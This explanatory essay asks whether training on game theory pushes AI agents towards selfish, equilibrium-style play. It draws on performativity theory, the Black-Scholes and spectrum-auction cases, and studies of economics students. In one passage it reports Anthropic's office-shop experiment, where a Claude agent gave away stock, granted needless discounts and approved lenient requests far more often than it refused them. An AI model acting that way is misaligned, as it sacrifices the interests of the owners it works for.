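# Does training on game theory make AI agents behave like homo economicus?

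## Homo economicus, the games that test for it, and how models learn

Homo economicus, or economic man, is an idealised agent in economic theory that cares only about its own payoff and chooses the best means to it. Opponents of John Stuart Mill first used the phrase in the late nineteenth century to criticise his political economy, which treated people solely as beings who desire wealth and can judge how to get it. Economists kept the idea because such an agent's behaviour is easy to deduce. The agent became the usual player in game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

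Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous collections of text, including writing on game theory. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) note that the models learn from economics textbooks and articles as well as from accounts of what people do, and they cite experiments in which models chose much as a textbook agent would. Economic sociologists argue that a theory can change the behaviour it describes, and this seems likely to happen in a system that learns almost everything from text. But Hadfield and Koh think the evidence on how even current models behave is too limited for economists to simply add AI agents to their existing economic models.

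The question matters in practice because AI agents, programs that use a language model to take actions for someone, have begun to trade. Agents already negotiate supplier contracts for companies, according to the payments news site PYMNTS in *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026). In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic ran a week-long market in which copies of its model Claude bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees, and no human stepped in once the haggling began. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, according to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an experiment in which another Claude agent set prices in the company's office shops. Consumer use is still tiny. Landymore's *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (2026) reports that the payment processor Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from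 agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026. Stripe's total payments over the same days a year earlier were $40 billion.

In the office market, some employees told their agents to bargain hard. After Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices those employees had set, the instruction made no statistically significant difference to what they earned or paid. The choice of model did make a difference. For the same item, Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, got $2.68 more as a seller than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, so the finding may not hold in other settings. If it does, a model's training could affect how well it bargains more than its owner's instructions do.

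### Three things the phrase can mean

"Behaving like homo economicus" can mean three different things. The agent may care only about its own payoff, it may play the equilibrium strategy given by game theory, or it may expect everyone else to be selfish.

People can have one of these without the others. A buyer for a food charity who haggles over every crate bargains like a textbook agent but wants nothing for herself. A generous man who hides his wallet in a crowded station expects others to be selfish but isn't selfish himself. Many selfish people are bad at working out what would serve them.

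For AI agents, "own payoff" also needs interpreting, because a model has no use for the points or dollars in a test. It pursues the payoff that its instructions assign to its side. When it bargains for a user, driving a hard bargain may reflect loyalty to that user rather than selfishness. A selfish choice in a game is therefore evidence of how the model treats the payoff assigned to its side, but doesn't establish that the model is greedy.

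### The prisoner's dilemma, once and many times

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs used here are 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 each | 0 for you, 5 for the other |
| **You defect** | 5 for you, 0 for the other | 1 each |

A player who defects gets 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Defection is therefore a dominant strategy, a choice that is best for a player whatever the others do. If both players defect, they get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating. A game like this, in which each player gains by not cooperating but all are worse off if nobody cooperates, is a social dilemma. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from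 which no player gains by changing only their own.

All of this assumes that the players want points for themselves. If a player instead wants the largest combined total, cooperation is dominant, because it yields a total of 6 rather than 5 if the other player cooperates and 5 rather than 2 if the other player defects. A model that cooperates in this game may therefore have fully understood the textbook reasoning and applied it to an unselfish goal.

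If the same two players play exactly ten rounds and both know it, backward induction solves the game from the last round to the first. Neither player's choice in round ten can affect a later round, so both defect. Both can foresee this in round nine, and since nothing they do then will change round ten, they defect in round nine too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Each player ends with 10 points instead of the 30 they would have earned by cooperating throughout.

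The argument requires each player to expect the other to follow the same chain of reasoning. A selfish player might instead face someone playing tit for tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other side's last move. Over ten rounds, defecting throughout earns the selfish player 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. Cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth earns 27 plus 5, or 32. So a player who cares only about points and expects the other to reciprocate will cooperate in the first nine rounds.

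Remove the known ending and the equilibrium analysis changes as well. Suppose that after every round there is a chance δ of another one. Suppose also that both players use a strategy that economists call grim trigger: cooperate until the other side defects, then defect for ever. A player who keeps cooperating can expect 3 points a round, worth 3/(1−δ) in all. A player who defects takes 5 now and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + δ/(1−δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

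3/(1−δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1−δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ (5−3)/(5−1) = 1/2. The numerator is what a player gains by cheating once, and the denominator is the gap between cheating a trusting partner and living with mutual defection. With δ at 0.9 the game lasts ten rounds on average, the same length as the fixed game above, yet two selfish players can now sustain cooperation, for an expected 30 points each against 14 for the one who cheats at the start.

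Students of game theory learn that defection is the rational choice when the game lasts one round or a known number of rounds. When the game is open-ended, mutual cooperation and permanent defection can both be equilibria, and the theory alone does not determine which one will occur. Varying whether the game has a known end is therefore a useful check on models. A model that had learned the theory would change its play, whereas one that had learned only that "rational players defect" would defect in every version.

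### Games that separate wants from beliefs

The stag hunt resembles the prisoner's dilemma but has no dominant strategy. Two hunters each choose to go after a stag, which takes both of them to catch, or a hare, which either can catch alone. Suppose a shared stag is worth 4 to each, a hare is worth 3, and a lone stag hunter gets 0. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are Nash equilibria. With these numbers, a selfish hunter should go for the stag if the chance that the other will do so is at least three in four. A player who picks the hare therefore shows mistrust, but not necessarily selfishness.

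The public goods game extends the social dilemma to a group. Four players each have 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among all four, including those who gave nothing. Each player ends with 32 tokens if everybody gives everything, and with 20 if nobody gives. A lone free-rider among three full contributors ends with 44, while the contributors get 24. A player gets back only 0.4 of each token they contribute, so giving nothing is the dominant strategy for a selfish player, although each contributed token adds 0.6 to the group's total. Many people are conditional cooperators, who cooperate when they expect enough others to do so. A conditional cooperator who expects too few others to cooperate gives nothing, making the same choice as homo economicus.

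In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, say $10 in whole dollars, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A selfish responder accepts any positive amount, so by backward induction a selfish proposer offers $1. But a selfish proposer who expects responders to reject anything under $4 should offer $4. High offers can therefore come from kindness or from fear of rejection. The dictator game removes that fear because the first player divides the money and the second has no say. This makes it the cleanest test of whether a player cares only about its own payoff, but it reveals almost nothing about strategic reasoning.

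In the beauty contest, by contrast, selfishness hardly matters, because everybody wants to win. Each player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The average cannot exceed 100, so the target cannot exceed about 67. If everybody sees that and stays below 67, the target cannot exceed about 44, and repeating this reasoning leads to 0, the Nash equilibrium. A player who expects the others to average 50 should name about 33. A player who names 0 against beginners has applied the theory correctly but will probably lose.

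### Where game theory enters a model's training

Economists were treating language models as players of such games before AI agents began to trade. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2026), first drafted in 2023 using GPT-3, proposed the name *homo silicus* for a language model used as a stand-in for people. A researcher gives the model money, information and preferences, as a theorist does with homo economicus, but then simulates its behavior instead of deducing it. The paper argues that the training text carries social information, both from people talking about what to buy, how to bargain or which job offer to take, and from published social science, including its theorems and experimental results. A model therefore learns from descriptions of homo economicus and from a great deal of evidence about how people depart from it.

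In dictator games run by Horton and colleagues, models told to be self-interested chose selfishly, and models told to care about equality chose the equal split. Without any instruction, some models chose the option with the largest total payoff, while others tended to be selfish. So a model's ability to act like homo economicus when told to doesn't show how it will act without instruction. Horton and colleagues also warn that a model may repeat results it has memorised. This is a greater concern for the standard games, because their solutions are widely published in textbooks.

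In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict a very large body of text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The guide *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes how developers clean up web pages and add code, digitised books and academic papers. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, used up to 5.9 trillion tokens at this stage for a model whose data and code are all public. The text can include game theory in textbook chapters, lecture handouts, journal articles or forum arguments about the prisoner's dilemma. The resulting base model learns how each sort of text tends to continue. "Defect" is a likely next word in a textbook's solution but less likely in a story about two loyal friends, so a base model need not have one settled way of playing. Outsiders usually cannot count how much game theory a given model has seen, because even developers who publish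 a model's weights (the numbers it computes with) often keep the data private.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or agent. Developers typically show it examples of good answers, then train it towards responses that people prefer or that better fit a set of written principles. Game theory can enter at either stage, if the examples include a worked economics exercise or a rater marks the equilibrium answer as correct. Raters can also reward generosity. In the office shops, the Claude agent gave away stock and granted needless discounts. Anthropic then put a second agent over it as chief executive, and that agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspects that training to be helpful caused many of these problems, and that the models made decisions as a friend who wants to be nice would. It inferred this from watching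 the shops, and did not run the same business with a model that lacked the training.

Reasoning training teaches a model to write out a long chain of steps before it answers. In a common method, the model attempts problems in mathematics or code, a program checks the final answers, and training reinforces the chains that led to correct ones. Exercises that ask for a Nash equilibrium suit this method because a program can check the answer. Practice on unrelated mathematics might also matter, because backward induction over ten rounds is the kind of long deduction that such training strengthens. None of this makes a model selfish by definition, since the training reward is for a right answer or a finished task and is separate from the points in a game. Hadfield and Koh add that although developers build AI agents by optimisation, nobody can be sure what the finished agents are optimising.

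The stages also overlap in practice. Ettinger and colleagues mixed instructions and written-out reasoning into a further 100 billion tokens of training before post-training began, so even their base model had been trained on some of the material that usually comes later. They released checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from every stage, along with a version that went straight from the base model to reward-based training. An experimenter can give each copy the same prisoner's dilemma and see at which stage the play changes.

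## The performativity thesis and when a theory can make itself true

Performativity is the claim that economic theories and tools help to shape the economic behaviour they describe. The word comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who used it for sentences that do something instead of reporting something. Someone who says "I apologise" or "I bet you sixpence" has, in the right circumstances, apologised or made a bet. It makes little sense to ask whether such sentences are true, so Austin asked whether they succeed, which depends on the right people following an accepted procedure. In *Performativity Rationalized* (2015; included in Boldyrev and Svetlova's 2016 collection *Enacting Dismal Science*), Guala describes his daughter holding a wedding for her dolls, which marries nobody even if she says every word of the ceremony.

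In 1998 the sociologist Michel Callon applied the idea to economics, by which he meant every activity that helps people understand, analyse or equip markets, inside or outside universities. He thought that homo economicus does not exist in nature, and that people calculate their own interests when a market gives them the equipment to do so. Santos and Rodrigues (2009), in *Economics as Social Engineering?*, retell one of his cases, a strawberry auction that opened in 1981 at Fontaines-en-Sologne in France. Trade had relied on personal relationships between growers and buyers. The auction moved it to a warehouse where the batches lay side by side and the price started high and came down. Callon thought this equipment mattered more than its users' talent for calculation.

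Santos and Rodrigues think Callon claimed too much. When Norway gave its fishermen quotas they could sell, Callon wrote that the reform had turned them into homines economici. He had no evidence of how they now made decisions, and inferred the change from the role economics had played in building the market. Santos and Rodrigues separate his strong claim, that economists can produce the selfish calculators of their theory, from his weak one, that economics helps people build markets and calculate in them. They think the strong claim rarely holds and the weak one is close to trivial. Healy (2006) has a similar worry in *MacKenzie's Engine*. An exchange, unlike Halley's Comet, exists only because people keep acting it out, so in one sense people "perform" every market, but that sense is not very interesting.

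### Grades of performativity

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie made the claim easier to test by dividing it into grades. *An Engine, Not a Camera* (MacKenzie, 2006) calls performativity generic when people outside universities use some piece of economics, and effective when using it changes what happens. Watching people use a theory can establish the generic kind but seldom the effective kind, because they might have done the same without it. The strongest grade is Barnesian performativity, where using a theory makes behaviour more like the theory's description of it. MacKenzie named it after the sociologist Barry Barnes, who wrote about facts that hold because people treat them as facts, such as a metal disc being money because everybody accepts it as money.

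The opposite case is counterperformativity, where using a theory makes people behave less as the theory predicts. MacKenzie and Bamford, in *Counterperformativity*, distinguish this from ordinary failure. A counterperformative forecast goes wrong because people act on it. For example, if a radio presenter tells drivers that a back road is empty, they will soon fill it.

Whether game theory makes AI agents play like homo economicus is a question about Barnesian performativity. A model that explains the prisoner's dilemma correctly, or mentions dominant strategies while it decides, gives evidence only of generic performativity. MacKenzie says that ideally one would compare the same process with and without the theory. Historians of markets can seldom do this cleanly, so they judge from what changed after a theory came into use. Researchers who can train two copies of a model on different text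 are better placed to make the comparison.

### The option formula

MacKenzie's main case comes from finance. A call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a set price up to a set date. Economists struggled for years to price these options because their formulas required a figure for how fast investors expected the share to rise, which nobody could measure. In 1973 Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula that did not require this figure, and Robert C. Merton supplied a more rigorous derivation.

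Guala's chapter explains the idea with a simplified example from MacKenzie's book. A share costs $100 today and will be worth either $50 or $200 in a year. An option gives its holder the right to buy the share then for $150. Suppose a trader buys one share and sells three of these options. If the share falls to $50, nobody uses the options and the trader has $50. If it rises to $200, the trader loses $50 on each option and again has $50. Because the package pays $50 either way, it should cost the same as any other safe $50 due in a year, which is $47.62 at 5% interest. The share costs $100, so the three options should sell for $52.38 in total, or $17.46 each.

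The calculation never uses the chance that the share will rise. The full formula applies the same reasoning to a share price that moves all the time, so the trader has to keep adjusting the package. It also needs one number that nobody can observe directly, the share's volatility, which is how widely its price swings.

The Black-Scholes formula described the market poorly at first. Black and Scholes tried it on a New York broker's records and found only a rough fit (MacKenzie, 2003, *An Equation and Its Worlds*). When an organised options exchange opened in Chicago in 1973, prices there were even further from the formula. By the second half of the decade, the differences between the formula and Chicago prices had become too small to matter economically.

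Black contributed to this by selling sheets of theoretical prices, which traders used to find options that were expensive or cheap compared with others on the same share. They sold the expensive ones and bought the cheap ones to cover their risk, which pushed prices towards the formula. The formula's main test is to work backwards from an option's market price to the volatility that would justify it. If the formula holds, all options on one share with the same expiry date should give the same volatility. The traders helped the formula pass this test because their trades removed differences that would have counted against it.

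Market conditions changed too. Black and Scholes had assumed that trading costs nothing, that anyone can borrow at the riskless rate of interest to buy shares, and that short selling (selling borrowed shares) carries no penalty. None of these assumptions was close to true in 1973. *Constructing a Market, Performing Theory* (MacKenzie and Millo, 2003) argues that the theory succeeded partly because markets changed in ways that made its assumptions more accurate. Sometimes the theory contributed directly to these changes. US rules barred investors from buying shares entirely on credit, but dealers whose shareholdings stayed close to the hedge that the formula recommended could avoid the limit and borrow much as the formula assumed.

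But not every formula would have come true. MacKenzie imagines that Black and Scholes had made an algebra mistake and published a formula that gave double the right price, which would be $34.92 in the example above. Anyone could then sell three options for $104.76, buy the share for $100, keep the $4.76 and receive another $50 in a year. People who bought options at that price would keep losing money until they stopped using the formula.

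The formula's close fit to option prices in the late 1970s did not last, and MacKenzie uses this to answer the objection that the formula was simply correct and traders took a few years to learn it. On 19 October 1987, the S&P 500 share index lost about 20% and futures contracts on it fell 29%. If share prices moved as the formula assumes, a fall of that size in the futures had a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶⁰. Option prices have fitted the formula less well since then. Options that protect against a large fall cost more than the formula implies, a pattern known as the volatility skew.

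The cause of that fit is less certain. New technology also made trading cheaper in those years, and MacKenzie accepts that a before-and-after comparison cannot prove that the theory caused the fit. Brisset (2017), in *On Performativity*, denies that the formula ever became self-fulfilling.

The crash is also MacKenzie and Bamford's main example of counterperformativity. People who use the model to limit their risk trade the underlying shares, and those trades can move share prices in ways that violate the model's assumptions. An investor who wants the protection of a put option (a right to sell at a set price) can imitate one by selling shares as the market falls. If many investors do this at once, they drive the market down further.

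Even while prices fitted the formula, the traders did not become homo economicus in every sense. MacKenzie proposes testing this by asking whether people still act for the group when a selfish person would leave it to others, as with unpaid blood donation. Players in a public goods game face the same choice. People had created the Chicago exchange partly by volunteering their time, and MacKenzie finds signs that its traders could still act together afterwards. A theory can therefore bring prices close to its predictions without making traders selfish.

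### The spectrum auctions

Game theory has its own famous case, the auctions of radio spectrum licences that the US Federal Communications Commission began in 1994. The commission had earlier allocated licences through hearings and then lotteries. Some game theorists advised the commission, and others advised the telephone companies that wanted to bid. The commission sold many licences at once over repeated rounds, so that companies could follow the prices and change the combination of licences they were bidding for. The sale raised billions of dollars, and *Fortune* magazine called it a triumph for game theory.

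Santos and Rodrigues describe the dispute that followed. Edward Nik-Khah argued that the theory could not settle which auction to use, and that the companies' interests played a major role in the choice. He also disputed the auction's success, pointing out that many winning businesses defaulted on their down payments and that large firms ended up with a high share of the licences. Guala replied that theory and laboratory experiments helped the chosen design beat its main rival, an auction in which companies bid for packages of licences.

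Both accounts could be partly right, and Guala himself called them largely complementary. But the game theorists conceded that no theorem specified the best auction for licences that can complement or replace one another, and this counts heavily against a Barnesian reading. Experimental economists had to combine partial theories with guesswork, test the result in the laboratory and build the electronic market. The theory probably affected the rules, but it made no overall prediction about this auction that the bidders could have made true.

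Researchers have since applied the word "performativity" to far more than markets. In a 2025 review, Caliskan, Unal, Polillo and MacKenzie examined 3,532 works with the word in their titles. Caliskan argues in *How Performativity Works Across Disciplines* (2026) that much of the apparent confusion arose because different disciplines were studying different effects. The reviewers suggest asking of a theory or description whether it changes the devices people use, the people themselves, other descriptions, or the networks that connect them. Black's price sheets were devices, while an AI agent that learned to be selfish from a textbook would be a changed actor. Caliskan also asks whether AI systems, which now produce scores and predictions on a large scale, are becoming "autonomous agents of performativity". Sorting cases by what changes does not settle when a theory can make itself true.

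### When believing a theory makes it true

Guala looks for the answer in game theory. Suppose two tribes bring their cattle to the same valley. If both graze a patch of land, they will fight, and if neither does, the grass goes to waste. Either tribe grazing alone is a Nash equilibrium, but the payoffs do not determine which tribe it should be. Then a shaman declares that the land to the north belongs to one tribe and the land to the south to the other. The tribes' preferences have not changed, but each now expects the other to keep to its side, so its own best reply is to do the same.

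Guala argues that the Black-Scholes formula did the same job. Before 1973, buyers and sellers of options could have settled on many different prices. Traders respected financial economics, and the formula was public and simple enough to use, so each trader could expect the others to use it too. In *Performativity* (2013), the philosopher Uskali Mäki objects to calling this performative. He argues that saying "I apologise" *is* the apology, whereas publishing a formula can only cause traders to behave differently. Guala replies that promises and weddings also work by changing what people expect of one another. Only the causal claim matters for AI agents, and it doesn't depend on whether "performative" is the right word.

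Guala's account implies that a theory of play believed by everyone can sustain itself only if following it is a best reply to others following it, which means it has to predict a Nash equilibrium. Suppose everyone came to believe that selfish players cooperate in a one-round prisoner's dilemma. Each would expect the other to cooperate, see that defecting yields 5 instead of 3, and defect, making the belief false.

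A theory that meets the condition may still not come true. People may never believe it, and even if they do, other things can go wrong. Guala gives the example of two people who agree to meet at noon. Both may believe in the plan and want to keep to it, but a burst tyre can still prevent the meeting.

In the stag hunt, the outcome depends on what players expect each other to do. If a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter and a hare is worth 3, a player hunts stag only if she thinks the chance that her partner will do so is above 3/4. Suppose everyone in a village expects 80% of partners to hunt stag. Hunting stag then has an expected value of 3.2, so they all do it. If an expert persuades them that the figure is really 70%, the expected value falls to 2.8 and they all switch to hare. The forecast is wrong because nobody now hunts stag. The villagers' preferences have not changed, but each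 gets 3 instead of 4. Had the expert convinced them that everyone would hunt stag, that forecast would have come true. Guala (2013), in *Reflexivity and Equilibria*, notes that both theorists and the people they study sometimes lack the information to find such tipping points.

In the two-thirds beauty contest, the success of the theory's recommended guess, 0, depends heavily on *everyone* believing the theory. Suppose one player follows the theory and names 0 in a large group whose guesses average 37. The best guess is then about 25, so she loses to anyone who guessed in the twenties. Even if half the group had followed the theory too, the average would be 18.5 and the best guess about 12. To guess well, she needed to forecast how these particular people would play.

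The prisoner's dilemma differs from the earlier examples because a textbook can change how someone plays without changing what she cares about. Suppose the game has the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and a player feels guilty if she exploits a cooperator, which reduces her payoff for doing so by 3 points. Her payoffs are then as follows.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
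| **She cooperates** | 3 | 0 |
| **She defects** | 5 − 3 = 2 | 1 |

Defection is no longer a dominant strategy. If she expects the other player to cooperate with probability p, cooperating has an expected payoff of 3p and defecting has an expected payoff of 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. She cooperates if 3p > 1 + p, or p > 1/2.

Suppose she starts with p at 0.7. Cooperating is worth 2.1 to her and defecting 1.7, so she cooperates. Then she reads a textbook in which rational players always defect, and lowers p to 0.2. Cooperating is now worth 0.6 and defecting 1.2, so she defects. She would still feel just as guilty about exploiting a cooperator, but she now thinks her partner will probably defect. If her partner has the same conscience and has read the same book, he defects too, and both have new evidence that the book was right.

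Whether she cooperates also depends on the size of her guilt, g. If g is above 2, she cooperates when p is above 1/(g − 1). If g is 2 or below, she never does better by cooperating than by defecting, however much she trusts her partner. A textbook that lowered her guilt from 3 to 1 would therefore make her defect by changing her preferences, and reassuring her about her partner would not make her cooperate again.

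Machine-learning researchers study a related effect called performative prediction, in which acting on a forecast changes the outcome. Suppose a borrower's chance of default is 10% plus half the chance the lender predicts, because the lender charges more interest when it predicts a higher risk. A prediction of 20% is then exactly right, while a prediction of 10% leads to a 15% chance of default. The lender may treat the 20% as a fact about the borrower, although half of it comes from the interest rate.

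### How this could work in a language model

Text about game theory could affect a language model's play by changing its preferences, its beliefs about other players or its reading of the situation. A model with changed preferences would give more weight to its own payoff. One with changed beliefs might still favour cooperation but expect its partner to defect like the players in textbooks. A changed reading is easier to imagine in a model than in a person. A model might treat a payoff table as an exam question and give the textbook answer, yet cooperate in a story about two neighbours who share a well.

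An experimenter can try to separate these explanations by telling the model that its partner has already cooperated, so that its beliefs about what the partner will do no longer affect its choice. In the guilt example, a player whose expectations had changed would go back to cooperating, since 3 is more than 2, while a player whose guilt had fallen from 3 to 1 would still defect, since 4 is more than 3. The experimenter can also test how the model reads the situation by presenting the same payoffs in a table and in a story. Both versions should state the partner's choice, because a story about neighbours might also make the model more trusting.

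Social norms are another possible explanation. Buchter argues in *Promoting Social Norms* that scientific descriptions can become self-fulfilling by promoting norms among the people who hear them. Someone who reads that rational people defect may come to feel she ought to defect. A language model might similarly treat defection as the correct answer, even when it expects the other player to cooperate and would otherwise have cooperated in return.

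All this could happen in a student of economics too, and the sociologist Anthony Giddens argued that people in general take up social scientists' ideas and act on them. But this differs from what Callon described. His calculating agent depends on a warehouse, a set of bidding rules or a sheet of prices, and a trader without the sheet loses much of the theory. A language model stores what it learned in its weights and brings it to every task, including tasks where game-theoretic reasoning is unwanted.

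MacKenzie suggests that a theory has less influence when it exists only in people's heads than when it is part of procedures and devices, which can affect people who doubt the theory or have never heard of it. An AI agent fits both descriptions. It has learned the theory from text, much as a reader does, but it is also a device that someone who knows no game theory can use to bargain.

Pretraining also lacks the check that MacKenzie relied on. He argued that a wrong option formula could not have lasted, because traders who used it would have lost money. In pretraining, a model improves by predicting the next word of the textbook, whether or not the textbook's advice would win the game. A habit of naming 0 against beginners could therefore survive pretraining indefinitely. Later training that rewards a model for its results in actual games might correct the habit, but only if the opponents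 in training resemble the ones it will meet.

Copies of the same model come closer than people usually do to meeting the requirement that everyone believe the theory. Most people have never studied game theory, so someone who has will often play against others who don't share her expectations. Two copies of one model have learned from the same text. If that text leads one copy to think the chance that its partner will hunt stag is below 3/4, the other will probably think so too, and both will hunt hare.

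## What studying economics does to people

Economics students are the closest human equivalent to a model trained on game theory. They spend years studying textbooks in which people maximise their own payoff, and since the 1960s researchers have tested whether they behave more selfishly than others. In most experiments they do, but it has been much harder to show that their courses caused the selfishness, an effect that would be Barnesian performativity in people.

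### How economics students play

In 1981 Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames published a public goods experiment in which first-year graduate students in economics put 20% of their money into the common pot. *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (Frank, Gilovich and Regan, 1993) gives the average for the other players as 49%, while the economist Yoram Bauman gives it as 41% on his website, Stand Up Economist. Marwell and Ames also asked what a fair contribution would be. Three-quarters of the other players said half or more, while over a third of the economics students refused to answer or gave replies too complex to classify.

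The comparison was poor. The economics graduate students were mostly men, who tend to cooperate less in these games, whereas the other players were high-school students and undergraduates, about half of them female. *The games economists play* (Gerlach, 2017) adds that a later attempt to replicate the result failed.

John Carter and Michael Irons (1991) had students play an ultimatum game over $10. Economics students offered less than other students and were willing to accept less, as the theory predicts. Carter and Irons had given the proposer's role to whoever did better in a word game, so Frank and colleagues suspect that some economics students felt they had earned a bigger share. Carter and Irons concluded that "economists are born, not made" because students who were just starting economics already played differently.

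Frank and colleagues had students play the prisoner's dilemma for real money. Players got $2 each if both cooperated and $1 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got $3 and the cooperator got nothing. Students met in groups of three, talked, and then chose privately how to play against each of the other two. The experimenters added a random sum to each payment so that nobody could work out what a partner had done. Across 267 games, economics majors defected 60% of the time and other students 39%. Part of the gap arose because more of the economics majors were men, but after adjusting for sex, age and the version of the game, economics majors were still about 17 percentage points more likely to defect.

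The gap almost disappeared when players could talk briefly and promise each other to cooperate, even though nobody could enforce the promises. Economics majors then defected 29% of the time and other students 26%, compared with 72% and 47% when they couldn't make promises.

### Selection or indoctrination

These gaps have two obvious explanations. Selfish people may be more likely to choose economics, which researchers call selection. Or studying economics may make people more selfish, which researchers call indoctrination even when the teacher doesn't intend it. Both could be true, and a single comparison of economists with other people cannot separate their effects.

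Frank and colleagues compared beginners with advanced students in the games without promises. Among students of other subjects, the defection rate was 54% in the first two years of university and 40% in the last two. Among economics majors it barely differed, at 74% and 70%. The researchers suggest that economics training may have held back a general drift towards cooperation. But the older and younger students were different people, and less selfish students may have dropped out of economics. The gap between economics majors and other students was also already 20 percentage points in the first two years, compared with 30 in the last two.

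A better design follows the same students over time. *Are Political Economists Selfish and Indoctrinated?* (Frey and Meier, 2003) did this with records from the University of Zurich, which asked every student each semester whether they wanted to give 7 francs to a fund for needy students and 5 francs to a fund for foreign students. The data covered 96,783 decisions by 28,586 students. About 62% of economics and business students gave to at least one fund, compared with 69% of other students. A gap already existed before the first lecture, when 68% of new economics students gave, compared with 73% of other new students.

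Frey and Meier tested for indoctrination by comparing each student's later decisions with their earlier ones, so that lasting differences between students could not affect the result. The comparison used only the 7,129 students who had changed their decision at least once. An extra semester of economics had no statistically significant effect on whether they gave.

The Zurich students chose between economics and business after about two years, and Frey and Meier had data on how some of them behaved before choosing. Of the future economists, 73% had given to a fund, compared with 61% of the future business students. So the selfish newcomers mostly went on to study business, while those who went on to study the most economic theory were already more generous than the average student. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the theory attracts selfish people, let alone that it makes people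 selfish.

Bauman and Elaina Rose (2011) used similar records from the University of Washington. Economics majors gave less than other students, but taking economics courses didn't reduce their giving. The courses did reduce giving among students majoring in something else. Perhaps the majors already gave so little that courses could hardly reduce it. Or perhaps the non-majors who chose economics courses were unusually easy to influence, which following the same people over time doesn't rule out. The economist Steven Landsburg objected that one of the groups students could donate to campaigned for lower tuition fees, and a student might refuse to support it out of concern for taxpayers. Bauman accepts that this is possible but finds it implausible given the other studies.

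*Does Economics Make you Selfish?* (Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues, 2019) presented early results from a study that the researchers published in 2023. They surveyed students in four intermediate microeconomics classes at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, and in one large nutrition class, at the start and end of a semester, with a final sample of 207. They measured selfishness with games instead of donations. The students played for real money in games that measured generosity and reciprocity, and could also earn money by correctly guessing how others would play.

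The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the nutrition class from the change in the economics classes. Suppose economics students give away $4 in September and $3.50 in December, while nutrition students give $5 and then $4.50. The $1 gap in September reflects selection. Both groups gave 50 cents less by December, so the estimated effect of the economics course is zero. If the economics students had given $3 in December, the estimated effect would be a 50-cent reduction in giving. The method assumes that without the course the two groups would have changed by the same amount.

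Girardi and colleagues found that taking an economics course had no discernible effect on students' generosity, reciprocity or expectations of other people, whatever the course's content. The only sizeable change was that economics students became less opposed to a very restrictive statement about immigration, and the researchers thought this finding needed more study before anyone relied on it. In a later summary, *Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative?*, Girardi (2024) says that intermediate microeconomics is the course that exposes undergraduates most intensively to homo economicus, which makes the lack of a discernible effect more informative. But a sample of about 200 could miss a small effect, and students usually take an introductory course first, which may already have changed them.

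University admissions offer another way to separate the effect of studying economics from selection. Some Chinese colleges admit students to a subject only above a cut-off score, and applicants who just pass are much like those who just fail. Chen and colleagues (2021) used such cut-offs and found that studying economics made no difference to play in trust, dictator or ultimatum games. Petersen, Sonnabend and Weibler (2025) describe this result in *Do Fields of Study Shape Social Preferences?*, but their own study suggests that studying economics does make a difference.

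Petersen and colleagues compared business students with social work students in Berlin, using dictator games and related games in which the player decides how much to leave for someone else. First-term business students were about twice as likely as first-term social work students to leave nothing, and final-term business students were about three times as likely. The researchers conclude that selection and training contribute roughly equally. The training effect was clearest when an earlier player had been stingy, as though the final-term students took this as permission.

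The paper is recent, but its data come from 2010, and it compares beginners with different students who were finishing their degrees. Petersen and colleagues argue that dropping out cannot explain the difference, because beginners and finishers in each subject held similar broad values. This is only indirect evidence, since two students can share general values and still differ in how generous they are with €10. The studies that track individuals or use admission cut-offs deserve more weight, and they find little sign that economics courses make people selfish, except among Bauman and Rose's non-majors.

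### A short lesson in how to play

Random assignment removes selection. Nobody can randomly assign students to four years of economics, but Ifcher and Zarghamee, in *The rapid evolution of homo economicus* (2018), randomly assigned 276 students at Santa Clara University to read one of three short lessons. One taught the textbook view that everyone is self-interested and tries to maximise their payment, and that a player should work backwards to find the choice that pays best. Another described how people play in real experiments. The control lesson explained how economists design games and gave no advice. Students played four games before and after the lesson, with $20 at stake in most of them.

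| | Textbook lesson: before | After | Control lesson: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum game, average offer | $8.76 | $4.70 | $8.37 | $7.76 |
| Ultimatum game, lowest offer accepted | $4.37 | $2.65 | $4.69 | $4.01 |
| Dictator game, average gift | $4.89 | $3.10 | $5.07 | $4.72 |
| Public goods game, average contribution | $6.99 | $5.99 | $6.83 | $6.45 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, share defecting | 59% | 82% | 63% | 74% |

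The textbook lesson cut ultimatum offers nearly in half. It also reduced gifts in the dictator game, which the lesson didn't cover and where beliefs about the other player don't matter. The extra rise in defection was only borderline statistically significant, though it was clearer among students who had understood the game. Public goods contributions fell, but not significantly.

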